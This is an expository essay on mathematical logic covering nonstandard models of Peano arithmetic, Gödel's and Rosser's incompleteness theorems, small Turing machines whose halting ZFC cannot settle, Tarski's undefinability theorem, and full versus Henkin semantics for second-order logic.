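Second-order induction excludes the extra numbers because it applies to every property, including being standard. PA's induction schema would exclude them too if some formula φ(x) were true of exactly the standard numbers in M. The induction axiom for φ would then imply that φ is true of everything in M, including c. Since c is not standard, there is no such formula. This holds even for formulas that mention c, because the schema also covers formulas that refer to numbers besides x.

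The induction schema is equivalent to the least number principle, the principle that if a formula is true of some number, there is a least number it is true of. Van Oosten sets the proof of this equivalence as an exercise. The extra numbers have no least member, because subtracting 1 from an extra number gives another. So no formula can be true of exactly the extra numbers.

This has a consequence called overspill. If a formula is true of every standard number in a nonstandard model, it must also be true of some extra number, since no formula is true of exactly the standard ones. *On Non-Standard Models of Peano Arithmetic and Tennenbaum's Theorem* (2013) uses overspill to carry facts about standard numbers over to nonstandard ones. Baez and Weiss, in *A Conversation about Nonstandard Models of Peano Arithmetic*, give a stronger version, which only requires a formula φ to be true of infinitely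 many standard numbers. It follows from applying overspill to the formula "some number that is at least x satisfies φ". This is true of every standard x, so it is also true of some extra x, and the number that satisfies φ must then be extra too.

For example, PA proves that for every x there is a positive y divisible by every number from 1 to x. For x = 4, one such y is 12, and for x = 10, one is 2,520. Since this is a theorem, it is also true in M when x is c. M therefore contains a positive number y divisible by every number from 1 to c, and so by every positive standard number. No ordinary positive number n has this property, because n is never divisible by n + 1. In the ultrapower, the sequence of factorials (1, 1, 2, 6, 24, 120, …) represents such a number. Every term from 120 onwards is divisible by 5, for example, so the number it represents is divisible by 5.

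M also has extra prime numbers. PA proves that every number above 1 has a prime divisor, so y + 1 has a prime divisor p. If p were standard, it would also divide y, and so it would divide their difference, 1, which no prime does. Every prime divisor of y + 1 is therefore nonstandard.

Suppose a positive number z in M is divisible by 1, 2, 3 and every other positive standard number. The formula "every number from 1 to x divides z" is then true of each standard x, so by overspill it is also true of some extra x. Therefore z is also divisible by every extra number up to that x.

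### How many countable models there are

PA has as many non-isomorphic countable models as there are real numbers. Harvard University's *Math 141b Problem Set 6* (2019) outlines a proof that uses divisibility to store information in a single number.

For any set X of standard primes, we can add a constant m to the language, with the axiom "p divides m" for each prime p in X and "p does not divide m" for every other standard prime. Any finite number of these axioms are true of an ordinary number, the product of the primes they require as divisors. By compactness and the downward Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, PA therefore has a countable model in which m codes X, meaning that the standard primes dividing m are exactly the members of X.

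A countable model has only countably many numbers, so it contains codes for only countably many sets of primes. But there are as many sets of primes as real numbers, and each has a code in some countable model, so there must be at least as many countable models as real numbers. There cannot be more, because we can relabel the elements of any countable model with the ordinary numbers and then encode its addition and multiplication tables as a set of ordinary numbers, and there are only as many such sets as real numbers.

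The proof also works for true arithmetic, so fixing the truth of every sentence does not reduce the number of countable models. *Classifying the complexity of models of arithmetic* (2025) describes a result of Antonio Montalbán and Dino Rossegger that gives a better idea of how varied the models are. Given any complete theory T that extends PA and any linear order L, one can build a model of T by adjoining new elements arranged in the order L, and one can recover L from the model. Different orders therefore lead to different models. The countable nonstandard models still all have the same order type, because L orders only certain special elements, and the numbers between them fill out the usual pattern.

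True arithmetic has nonstandard models, but no formulas of arithmetic can define one inside the ordinary numbers. This follows from a result in *Rigid Theories* (Engler and Zayton, 2026) about rereading a theory in its own language, by choosing formulas to serve as new definitions of "number", + and × under which all the theorems remain true. The paper shows that in true arithmetic every such rereading is isomorphic to the original, by an isomorphism that a formula defines.

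### What all the models agree on

Although the models of PA vary, calculations with particular numbers give the same results in all of them. Robinson arithmetic already proves every true equation between particular numbers, and van Oosten extends this to inequalities and to any true statement, such as "17 is prime", in which "all" and "some" range only up to a fixed limit. PA proves that the numbers below 17 are exactly 0, 1, …, 16, so every model has the same seventeen candidates to check, with the same results. Every model of PA begins with a copy of the standard numbers, with their usual sums and products.

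If some ordinary number has a property that such a calculation can check, PA also proves that a number with the property exists. *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* gives the example of a program that halts at step 97. Every model contains 97, so the program halts in every model.

Models of PA can differ on whether any number has a checkable property when no ordinary number has it, because an extra number might. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For any particular even number, one can check this by trying all the smaller primes. If the conjecture is false, some ordinary number is a counterexample in every model of PA. If the conjecture is true, some models might still contain a nonstandard counterexample, in which case PA could not prove the conjecture.

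### No first-order axioms for "finite"

The axioms would rule out the extra numbers if they could require every number to be finitely many steps from 0, but first-order logic cannot express this. Similarly, as shown earlier with the compactness theorem, no first-order theory has exactly the finite structures as its models.

Perhaps the language just lacks the right word. Suppose we add a new symbol Fin to the language of PA, intended to mean "has only finitely many numbers below it", together with any first-order axioms about Fin that are true of the ordinary numbers under this reading. Every ordinary number has only finitely many numbers below it, so one of these axioms might be ∀x Fin(x). Now add the constant c again, with the axioms

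Fin(c), c > 0, c > 1, c > 2, …

Every finite part of this theory is true of the ordinary numbers when c names a large enough number. By compactness, the whole theory has a model. In that model Fin is true of c, although infinitely many numbers are below c. So any axioms we choose for Fin also allow an interpretation in which Fin is true of something infinite.

The same argument works outside arithmetic. An example from the University of Colorado uses groups in which every element has finite order, meaning that repeatedly multiplying the element by itself eventually gives the identity element 1. The hours on an n-hour clock form such a group, with addition of hours as the multiplication and n o'clock as the identity. We can take any first-order sentences that are true of all such groups and add a constant c with the axioms c ≠ 1, c · c ≠ 1, c · c · c ≠ 1, and so on. Any finite number of these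 axioms hold in a large enough clock, with c as one o'clock. By compactness, some group satisfies all the sentences and axioms, and in that group repeatedly multiplying c by itself never gives the identity.

PA does have a formula for "finite sequence", because Gödel found a way to code a sequence of numbers as a pair of numbers and recover its terms by taking remainders. But the length of a sequence is itself a number, and in a nonstandard model that number can be c. A proof is a finite sequence of steps, so an object in a nonstandard model can satisfy PA's formula for "proof" and still have infinitely many steps. In some models of PA, one of these objects counts as a proof of a contradiction from PA.

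## What does Gödel's incompleteness theorem add?

The compactness theorem shows that every first-order theory true of the ordinary numbers also has models with extra numbers. It doesn't settle whether a theory's models disagree about any sentence. The models of true arithmetic, for example, never do. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that the models disagree if a program can list the axioms and the theory contains a modest amount of arithmetic. His proof also shows how to write a sentence on which they differ.

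### "Some number passes" and "every number passes"

A check, in what follows, is a property that a calculation can test for any given number, such as being prime. In the language of PA, it is a formula whose "all" and "some" range only up to a limit that the formula sets, as in "no number between 1 and x divides x". From a check φ we can form two sentences:

- Some number passes: ∃x φ(x)
- Every number passes: ∀x φ(x)

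Logicians call these Σ₁ and Π₁ sentences. Goldbach's conjecture is of the "every number passes" kind.

If some number passes a mechanical check, PA can prove this by carrying out the calculation for that number. PA can therefore refute any false claim that every number passes, by proving that some number fails. Goldbach's conjecture is a claim of this kind, so if someone showed that PA cannot settle it, the conjecture would be true.

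This argument doesn't work for true sentences of the form "every number passes this check". Testing 0, 1, 2 and so on never ends, and a proof has to cover every number in finitely many steps. Induction sometimes makes this possible, but Gödel showed that some true sentences of this form can't be proved from the axioms.

### Coding proofs as numbers

Gödel's first step was to turn statements about proofs into statements about numbers. We give each symbol of the language a positive whole number, and code a sequence of numbers as a product of prime powers. The sequence 3, 1, 2 becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600, and factoring 600 recovers the sequence. A formula is a sequence of symbols, so it has a code, and a proof is a sequence of formulas, so it has one too. Other codings work as well, provided a program can translate in both directions. We write ⌜A⌝ for the numeral for the code of a sentence A.

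A program can check whether a sequence of formulas is a proof, so there is a formula Prf(x, y) that expresses "x codes a proof of the sentence with code y". Robinson arithmetic proves Prf(n, ⌜A⌝) if the number n codes a proof of A, and proves ¬Prf(n, ⌜A⌝) if n does not.

"Provable" is then written ∃x Prf(x, y), or Prov(y) for short. For any sentence A, Prov(⌜A⌝) is a "some number passes" sentence, so if PA proves A, it also proves Prov(⌜A⌝). If PA does not prove A, then ¬Prov(⌜A⌝) is true, but this is an "every number passes" sentence, which PA may be unable to prove.

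### The undecided sentence

Gödel needed a sentence G that is provably equivalent to ¬Prov(⌜G⌝). Let B(x) be a formula with one free variable, x, and let b be its code. Replacing x with the numeral for b gives the sentence B(b). Let d be the function that takes b to the code of B(b). A program can compute d, so the language of PA can express it.

Now let B(x) be the formula ¬Prov(d(x)), "the sentence with code d(x) has no proof", and let b be its code. Then B(b) is "the sentence with code d(b) has no proof". But d(b) is the code of B(b) itself, so B(b) is the sentence G we wanted. The same construction works for any formula in place of ¬Prov, a result logicians call the diagonal lemma.

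The lemma shows that PA proves that G and ¬Prov(⌜G⌝) have the same truth value, and the proof of the theorem uses only this equivalence. The lemma doesn't show that the two sentences have the same meaning, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends caution about the common description of G as a sentence that says "I am not provable".

Suppose PA proves G. Then it also proves Prov(⌜G⌝), since it proves Prov(⌜φ⌝) for every sentence φ it proves. But by the equivalence it proves ¬Prov(⌜G⌝) as well, so PA is inconsistent.

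Suppose instead that PA proves ¬G. By the equivalence, it also proves that some number codes a proof of G. If PA is consistent, no number codes such a proof, because otherwise PA would prove both G and ¬G. So a consistent PA would be proving a false "some number passes" sentence. A theory that never proves a false sentence of this kind is 1-consistent, and PA is 1-consistent if its axioms are true of the ordinary numbers.

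The argument applies to any theory F that contains Robinson arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. If F is consistent, it does not prove its Gödel sentence G, and if F is 1-consistent, it does not refute G either. The result extends to theories that are not about numbers, such as ZFC, as long as we can translate Robinson arithmetic into the theory's language so that the translated axioms are theorems.

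G is also true if F is consistent. It is equivalent to the sentence that no number codes a proof of G in F, and the first half of the argument shows that no number does. G is therefore "true but unprovable", provided that "unprovable" means unprovable in F, since the theory F + G proves G in one line.

### Rosser's improvement

In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser replaced 1-consistency with plain consistency by using a different sentence, R. It is provably equivalent to:

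For every number that codes a proof of R, some smaller number codes a proof of ¬R.

Suppose a consistent theory F proves R, and n codes the proof. Since F is consistent, no number codes a proof of ¬R, and Robinson arithmetic proves this for each of the finitely many numbers below n. So F proves that n codes a proof of R and that no smaller number codes a proof of ¬R. That contradicts R, so F also proves ¬R, which contradicts the assumption that F is consistent.

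Now suppose F proves ¬R, and m codes the proof. No number up to m codes a proof of R, and Robinson arithmetic can again verify this. So F proves that any number coding a proof of R is larger than m. Since m codes a proof of ¬R, F also proves R and is again inconsistent. A consistent F can therefore neither prove nor refute R.

### The second theorem

The sentence Con(PA) is ¬Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝), which is true if no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. It is another "every number passes" sentence. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that if PA is consistent, PA does not prove Con(PA).

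*Gödel's theorems* (Detlefsen, 1998) outlines the proof, which carries out part of the first theorem's proof inside the theory. In PA, the argument runs as follows. Suppose G has a proof. Then Prov(⌜G⌝) has a proof too. But Prov(⌜G⌝) provably implies ¬G, so ¬G also has a proof. The proofs of G and ¬G combine into a proof of 0 = 1. So if there is no proof of 0 = 1, there is no proof of G, and therefore G is true.

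PA thus proves Con(PA) → G. If it also proved Con(PA), it would prove G, which the first theorem excludes. Conversely, if PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including G, so G implies Con(PA). The two sentences are therefore equivalent in PA.

Gödel announced the first theorem at a conference in Königsberg on 7 September 1930. Von Neumann was in the audience, and on 20 November he wrote to Gödel that he had discovered a remarkable corollary, the unprovability of consistency. Gödel had already found it and submitted it for publication.

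The second theorem depends on how we write the consistency sentence. On a definition of "provable" based on Rosser's idea, a proof of A counts only if no smaller number codes a proof of ¬A. If PA is consistent, exactly the same sentences are provable on this definition as on the usual one. Yet PA proves that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense. So PA can prove different things about two formulas that are true of exactly the same ordinary numbers. The second theorem applies only if the formula for "provable" meets further conditions. One is that PA can prove that if G has a proof, then so does Prov(⌜G⌝).

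PA's consistency can still be proved by other means. Gerhard Gentzen proved it in 1936 using induction along an ordering longer than that of the whole numbers, up to a point called ε₀. The second theorem implies that PA cannot prove that this form of induction is valid.

### A model in which PA is inconsistent

Assume that PA is consistent. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), adding ¬Con(PA) as an axiom leads to no contradiction. By the completeness theorem, every consistent first-order theory has a model, so some model M satisfies all the axioms of PA and also the sentence "some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from PA".

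Let e be an object in M that satisfies the formula Prf(x, ⌜0 = 1⌝). For each standard number n, PA proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. Since M is a model of PA, e must be nonstandard. No one could write out the "proof" that e codes, because e is larger than every standard number. The existence of e doesn't make PA inconsistent, since a real proof of 0 = 1 would have a standard number as its code.

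The theory PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, but it proves that it is inconsistent, because any contradiction derived from PA can also be derived in the larger theory. It therefore refutes its own Gödel sentence G, which is why Gödel's original argument needed 1-consistency. The ordinary numbers are not a model of this theory, so all its models are nonstandard. Consistency is therefore a weak test of whether axioms describe what their author meant. Someone who added ¬Con(PA) to PA by mistake would never derive a contradiction, but the resulting axioms would describe only unintended structures.

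### A small machine that ZFC cannot settle

The same thing happens with a short program. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with an endless tape of 0s and 1s and a finite table of rules, called states. Quanta Magazine's *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation's Limits* explains that each rule has one instruction for reading a 0 and another for reading a 1. An instruction might be to write 1, move one step right and go to rule C. One special instruction stops the machine.

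A program can list the theorems of ZFC, so we can build a machine that searches all proofs and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZFC can't prove this, since it would then prove its own consistency. If ZFC is also 1-consistent, it can't prove that the machine halts. In a model of ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC), the machine "halts" after a nonstandard number of steps.

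How small can such a machine be? In his MIT thesis, *A relatively small turing machine whose behavior is independent of set theory* (2015), Adam Yedidia described one with 340,943 states whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle, if it is consistent. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* keeps a record of later improvements:

| States | Date | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
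| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

The current record is thus 215 states. Its table has 430 instructions of ten bits each, so about 540 bytes specify the machine completely, but ZFC still can't settle its behaviour.

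Some of these figures are more secure than others. The 7,910-state machine relies on a result of Harvey Friedman's that has no published proof. In an exchange about the records, Ligocki and House describe the machines down to 432 states as believable but vulnerable to minor bugs, since no one seemed to have formally verified them. The wiki links the 254-, 230- and 215-state results to files for Rocq, a program that checks formal proofs. Reshetnikov used Anthropic's AI model Claude to formalize the 215-state result.

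O'Rear's and Wade's machines need fewer states because they search for contradictions in a weaker theory that leaves out ZFC's axioms of choice and regularity. (Regularity rules out sets that contain themselves, among others.) Ligocki and House explain why this theory is inconsistent if ZFC is, so that the machines would still find a contradiction. One can prove in the weaker theory that regularity holds among the sets built up in stages from the empty set, so a proof of a contradiction that uses regularity translates into one that doesn't. A similar translation, due to Gödel, eliminates the axiom of choice.

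Aaronson, a computer scientist, describes a consequence in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*. Let BB(n) be the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that halts when started on a tape of 0s. This is a definite number for each n. But if ZFC could prove the value of BB(215), it could also prove that the contradiction-seeking machine runs forever, because a simulation of that many steps would show that the machine hadn't halted. So ZFC can't prove the value of BB(215), or of BB(n) for any larger n.

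ZFC proves the value of BB(5), so the first value it can't prove is somewhere between BB(6) and BB(215). Aaronson once conjectured that it comes at 20 states or fewer, and in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* he suggested 7, 8 or 9.

Machines that test well-known conjectures have similar sizes. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) mentions a 4,888-state machine that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and a claimed 27-state version that still needed a proof of correctness. For the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of primes, the corresponding figures are 5,372 and 744. No one knows whether ZFC settles either conjecture.

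Undecided sentences can also be claims about equations. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Martin Davis, Putnam and Julia Robinson, that every "some number passes" sentence is equivalent to the claim that a certain polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. So for any 1-consistent theory with listable axioms, there are equations that have no whole-number solution but that the theory can't prove unsolvable. Merlin Carl and Boris Moroz constructed such an equation for one strong set theory in 2012.

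### An undecided sentence from ordinary mathematics

The sentences in these examples are about proofs, at least indirectly, but the problem also arises in ordinary mathematics. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein proved a theorem that is not about proofs or machines. It concerns sequences that start with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. For example, 4 is 2². Changing every 2 into a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term, 3³ − 1 = 26. Written with powers of 3, 26 is 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2, and changing every 3 into a 4 and subtracting 1 gives 41. The next steps change 4 into 5, then 5 into 6, and so on, subtracting 1 each time.

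Goodstein's theorem is that this sequence eventually reaches 0, whatever the starting number. It takes five steps from 3, but from 4 the number of steps has more than 121 million digits.

Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, which says that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. Yet PA can prove this for each standard starting number, because it proves every true statement that some number passes a mechanical check. The theorem is false in some nonstandard models of PA, but it fails there only for nonstandard starting numbers.

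Mathematicians accept Goodstein's theorem because they can prove it in set theory. But ZFC, if it is consistent, neither proves nor refutes the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no set has a size strictly between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no indication of whether the hypothesis is true, false or perhaps neither. So when a theory leaves a sentence undecided, we can infer little from that about whether the sentence has a definite truth value.

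### Undecided sentences and multiple structures

If first-order axioms leave a sentence undecided, they have at least two non-isomorphic models. The converse is false, because the successor theory has non-isomorphic models but leaves no sentence undecided. The table below compares four theories of the whole numbers.

| Theory | Can a program list the axioms? | Is every sentence provable or refutable? | Are all models isomorphic? |
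|---|---|---|---|
| PA | Yes | No | No |
| True arithmetic | No | Yes | No |
| Presburger arithmetic (addition only) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second-order arithmetic, with induction for every set of numbers | Yes | No | Yes |

True arithmetic is consistent, contains Robinson arithmetic, and proves or refutes every sentence, so the first theorem implies that no program can list its axioms. The theorem doesn't apply to Presburger arithmetic, which can't express enough about codes and proofs without multiplication.

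All models of second-order arithmetic are isomorphic, so they agree on every sentence. But a program that used a fixed set of proof rules and produced only true sentences would still miss some true arithmetical ones. Otherwise it could list all of true arithmetic, which no program can do. Sentences are left undecided here because the proof rules are incomplete, not because the sentences have different truth values in different models. "Second-order arithmetic" also names a first-order theory with separate variables for numbers and sets of numbers, which would have the same entries in the table as PA.

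Yudkowsky's dialogues use Gödel's completeness and incompleteness theorems together to show that first-order axioms cannot pin down the numbers. If some axioms did, then G, which is true of the ordinary numbers, would be true in every model of the axioms, and so by the completeness theorem it would be provable from them. But the incompleteness theorem implies that it is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes essentially the same argument, and adds that any object witnessing ¬G in a model must come after all the ordinary numbers.

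This derivation is sound for any theory to which the incompleteness theorem applies, and the theorem requires that a program can list the theory's axioms. The dialogue states the conclusion for first-order logic in general, which doesn't follow. True arithmetic and Presburger arithmetic have no undecided sentences for the argument to use. The compactness argument, which the dialogue gives next, covers both. Compactness therefore shows that more theories have unintended models, while incompleteness shows that the models of a listable theory can differ on a specific sentence.

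### Why adding the missing sentence never finishes the job

Adding G to PA as a new axiom does not make the theory complete. A program can still list the axioms of PA + G, so the new theory has an undecided sentence of its own. Similarly, PA + Con(PA) does not prove its own consistency, and if we add that consistency statement as another axiom, the resulting theory does not prove its own consistency either.

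We can also combine all of these theories, one for each finite number of additions. A program can list the combined axioms, so the combined theory can't prove its own consistency either, and we can keep adding axioms. Alan Turing studied infinite sequences of this kind in 1939. He showed that for every true "every number passes" sentence, there is a sequence that proves it one step after combining all the finite stages. In 1962 Solomon Feferman showed that longer sequences, which add a stronger principle than consistency, can prove every true sentence of arithmetic.

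These results are consistent with Gödel's theorem because they don't provide a method for finding truths. Each infinite stage needs a program that lists the earlier theories, and different programs for the same stage can lead to different theorems. Turing's proof uses a program with the desired sentence built into it, so that the program describes a genuine stage only if the sentence is true. One would therefore need to know that the sentence is true before trusting the sequence that proves it. No program can determine in general which programs describe genuine stages.

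The axioms of PA also do not determine whether to add G or ¬G, since either can be added consistently. The reason to choose G is that it is true of the ordinary numbers if PA is consistent, but giving that reason requires already having those numbers in mind.

### Truth has no formula

We can't replace the list of axioms with a single axiom stating that every truth of arithmetic holds, because that axiom would need a formula for "true". By Tarski's undefinability theorem, no formula Tr(x) in the language of arithmetic is true of exactly the codes of the sentences that are true of the ordinary numbers.

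The proof uses the diagonal lemma again. If there were such a formula Tr(x), we could apply the lemma to ¬Tr(x) and get a sentence L equivalent to ¬Tr(⌜L⌝). Then L would be true if and only if it was not true.

An arithmetic formula can define provability in PA but not truth, so the two cannot coincide. If everything provable is true, some truths must therefore be unprovable, though this argument doesn't identify one. Gödel first arrived at incompleteness this way. Many philosophers in Vienna at the time distrusted the notion of truth, so he worked out the version with an explicit sentence and a condition on what the theory proves.

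Richer languages can define arithmetical truth, including the language of set theory and the language with an extra symbol that Kleene, Craig and Vaught used to replace infinitely many axioms with one. But Tarski's theorem also applies to each richer language, so no formula in that language defines its truths. For the same reason, no single sentence in the language of PA expresses that everything PA proves is true, although that is a natural thing to want from a set of axioms.

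### Do people see truths that machines cannot?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines. For any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, there is a sentence it can't prove, but Lucas claimed that we can see the sentence is true. The physicist Roger Penrose made similar arguments in books published in 1989 and 1994.

The usual reply goes back to Putnam in 1960. Gödel's argument shows that if a theory F is consistent, then G is true. PA can itself prove the conditional Con(PA) → G, so a person has no advantage over the machine on that point. To conclude that G is true, a person also has to know that F is consistent. This may seem easy for PA, but Lucas's argument requires people to be able to recognize the consistency of every theory that might describe a machine, including very long and complicated ones, and there is no reason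 to think they can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is wide agreement that Lucas's argument fails, though Lucas and Penrose have both replied to their critics.

Yudkowsky's logician raises a different objection, that G does not follow from the first-order axioms because it is false in some of their models. This is correct, and it is a good reply to anyone who claims to see that G follows from the axioms alone. But Lucas can say he means that G is true in the ordinary numbers, which does follow if PA is consistent. Putnam's objection still applies to this claim.

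Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are equations that no human could ever prove to have or lack whole-number solutions. He preferred the first alternative but recognized that his theorems didn't rule out the second. Benacerraf reached a similar position in 1967, concluding that he might well be a Turing machine, but if so he could not find out which one.

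## Does second-order logic rule out the extra numbers?

PA's induction schema lets in extra numbers because it covers only the properties that a formula describes. Second-order logic has variables for properties, so it can state induction for all of them at once:

∀P ((P(0) ∧ ∀x (P(x) → P(Sx))) → ∀x P(x))

Dedekind's theory consists of this axiom and two of the successor axioms, ∀x Sx ≠ 0 and ∀x∀y (Sx = Sy → x = y). Joining the three with ∧ gives a single sentence, D. D needs no axioms for addition and multiplication, because second-order logic also has variables for functions and can define both operations. Addition, for instance, is the only function H such that H(x, 0) = x and H(x, Sy) = S(H(x, y)) for all x and y.

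A single second-order sentence can still allow the extra numbers. The theorem of Kleene, Craig and Vaught turns PA into one sentence with an additional relation symbol R. Putting "there is a relation R such that" in front gives a second-order sentence with exactly the same models as PA, including the nonstandard ones. Väänänen (2025) notes in *Model theory of second order logic* that this works for every computably axiomatized first-order theory with only infinite models. Whether D excludes the extra numbers depends on what "for every property P" covers.

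### Dedekind's theorem

In the full semantics of second-order logic, ∀P ranges over every subset of the domain, whether or not a formula describes it. Dedekind proved in 1888 that any two models of D are then isomorphic.

Let M and N be models of D. Write 0 and S for the zero and successor of M, and 0′ and S′ for those of N. We want to pair 0 with 0′ and, whenever we have paired a with b, to pair Sa with S′b. To define this matching without relying on "and so on", call a set of pairs closed if it contains (0, 0′) and, for every pair (a, b) in it, also contains (Sa, S′b). The matching consists of the pairs that belong to every closed set. It is the smallest closed set, so deleting any pair from it leaves a set that is not closed.

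Induction in M shows that every object in M has exactly one partner in N:

- 0 has the partner 0′. Suppose it had another partner, b. Since 0 is not a successor in M, no other pair in the matching requires (0, b) to be there. We could delete (0, b) and still have a closed set, which is impossible.
- Suppose a has exactly one partner, b. Then Sa has the partner S′b. Suppose it had another partner, c. Only a pair (d, e) with Sd = Sa and S′e = c could require (Sa, c) to be there. But then d = a, because different objects have different successors, so e = b and c is just S′b. We could therefore delete (Sa, c) and still have a closed set, which is again impossible.

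The same argument by induction in N shows that every object in N has exactly one partner in M. The matching is therefore one to one, covers both domains and respects zero and successor. If the models also have + and ×, another induction shows that the matching respects those too.

The proof applies induction to the property "has exactly one partner in N", which refers to a second structure. If N is the ordinary numbers and M is a nonstandard model of PA, the matching reaches only the standard numbers in M. No formula describes the set of objects with partners, so PA has no induction axiom for it. In the full semantics this set is one of the values of P, so the second-order axiom is false in M and M is not a model of D.

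Other familiar structures have similar axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) gives the example of the real numbers, whose axioms are the usual laws of arithmetic and order plus the statement that every nonempty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound. This last axiom excludes the fractions, because those whose square is below 2 have no least upper bound among the fractions. Väänänen remarks that it is hard to find a structure that no second-order sentence pins down. There must be many, because there are only countably many sentences but as many non-isomorphic countable structures as real numbers.

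### Why no proof system is complete

A second-order sentence is valid if it is true in every structure. Let A be the conjunction of D and Q3–Q6, the axioms for + and ×. By Dedekind's theorem, the ordinary numbers are the only model of A up to isomorphism. An arithmetical sentence φ is therefore true of the ordinary numbers exactly when A → φ is valid.

Suppose second-order logic had a complete proof system, with rules that a program can check and that derive all the valid sentences and no others. A program could then list the valid sentences by searching through all proofs. For every arithmetical sentence φ, the list would eventually include A → φ if φ is true and A → ¬φ if φ is false, so the program could also list the true sentences of arithmetic. No program can do that, by Gödel's first theorem. Second-order logic therefore has no complete proof system, and the same argument applies to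 any other logic in which a single sentence pins down the ordinary numbers with + and ×.

If we allow infinitely many premises, a simpler argument works without Gödel's theorem. We add to D a constant c and the axioms c ≠ 0, c ≠ S0, c ≠ SS0 and so on. The whole list has no model, so a contradiction follows from it. But every finite part has a model, in which c names some large ordinary number. Since a proof can use only finitely many premises, no sound rules can derive the contradiction. Compactness, which produced the extra numbers in first-order logic, fails in second-order logic.

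The set of valid second-order sentences is much more complicated than true arithmetic. Jaakko Hintikka and Richard Montague showed that no second-order formula about the ordinary numbers can define this set. Väänänen later proved the same for formulas about any structure that a second-order sentence pins down.

In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Second-Order Logic*, a sequel to the ones discussed earlier, one speaker gives this as a major reason why some mathematicians distrust second-order logic. The speaker asks what it means to believe axioms whose consequences one cannot derive. For example, let T be the theory with A as its axiom and the usual second-order rules of proof. Con(T) is true in the only model of A, so it follows from A in the full semantics. But by Gödel's second theorem, T cannot prove it.

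### Henkin semantics

In 1950 Leon Henkin recovered a completeness theorem by changing what the property variables range over. A general model consists of an ordinary structure and a collection G of subsets, relations and functions on its domain. "For every property P" then means "for every P in G". If G contains every subset, relation and function on the domain, the result is the full semantics.

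The usual proof rules extend those of first-order logic to the new variables and add the comprehension schema. For each formula φ(x) in which P does not occur free, this has the axiom

∃P ∀x (P(x) ↔ φ(x))

where ↔ is "if and only if". Logicians often add a form of the axiom of choice as well. A general model in which all these axioms are true is a Henkin model. Henkin proved that the rules derive a sentence exactly when it is true in every Henkin model.

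Second-order logic with Henkin semantics is compact as well as complete, so the extra numbers return. Every finite part of the list D, c ≠ 0, c ≠ S0, … has a model, so the whole list has a Henkin model. Its domain contains a nonstandard number, and its collection G of sets does not contain the set of standard numbers. D is still true in this model because every set in G that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members contains the whole domain.

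No sentence can express the requirement that G contain every subset, so we can't add it as an axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the sentence "for every property X there is a property Y that holds of the same objects". This is true in every general model because both quantifiers range over G, so Y can be X itself.

People often describe Henkin semantics as a return to first-order logic, because we can treat the objects and the members of G as two sorts of thing, related by "belongs to", and use ordinary first-order quantifiers over each sort. Väänänen finds this description somewhat misleading. Comprehension forces G to contain every set that a formula defines, including all finite sets, so even a Henkin model of a very simple theory has a rich structure. He compares such models to those of PA and ZFC.

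### Why a proof checker cannot tell the difference

A program that checks second-order proofs compares strings of symbols with a fixed set of rules. It works the same way whether P ranges over every subset or only over the members of some G. The rules are sound on both readings, so a mathematician who intends the full semantics and one who intends Henkin semantics can use the same checker.

One can also translate each second-order proof line by line into first-order logic with two sorts of variables, lower-case letters for objects and capitals for collections. Yudkowsky's sceptical speaker concludes that second-order logic gets its supposed extra power from an interpretation we have to take on faith.

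Second-order rules prove more about numbers than PA does, including Con(PA). The extra strength comes from comprehension for all formulas, since the restricted comprehension of ACA₀ adds nothing to what PA proves about numbers. First-order set theory proves still more, since ZFC can construct a model of second-order arithmetic and so prove its consistency. Adding first-order axioms about sets is therefore enough to get more theorems about numbers, but it cannot guarantee that the resulting theory's models contain no extra numbers.

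### Does "all properties" presuppose sets?

The philosopher W. V. Quine called second-order logic "set theory in sheep's clothing". The full semantics does seem to bring in a good deal of set theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a second-order sentence, with only logical symbols, that has a model if and only if the continuum hypothesis is true. Roughly, it is the conjunction of three claims:

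- Part of the domain, U, is arranged like the whole numbers.
- The objects outside U correspond one to one to the subsets of U.
- Every subset of the domain is either as large as the whole domain or no larger than U.

A similar sentence has a model if and only if the continuum hypothesis is false. If ZFC is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute the hypothesis, so it cannot determine which of these two sentences has a model. A first-order sentence has a model exactly when no contradiction can be derived from it, and whether one can be derived does not depend on how many subsets an infinite set has.

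According to the encyclopedia, second-order logic does not commit us to as many objects as set theory does, though Quine's phrase also suggests that it does. The axioms of second-order logic, including comprehension and choice, are true in a domain with a single object. To prove that anything infinite exists, we have to add the assumption that the domain is large enough.

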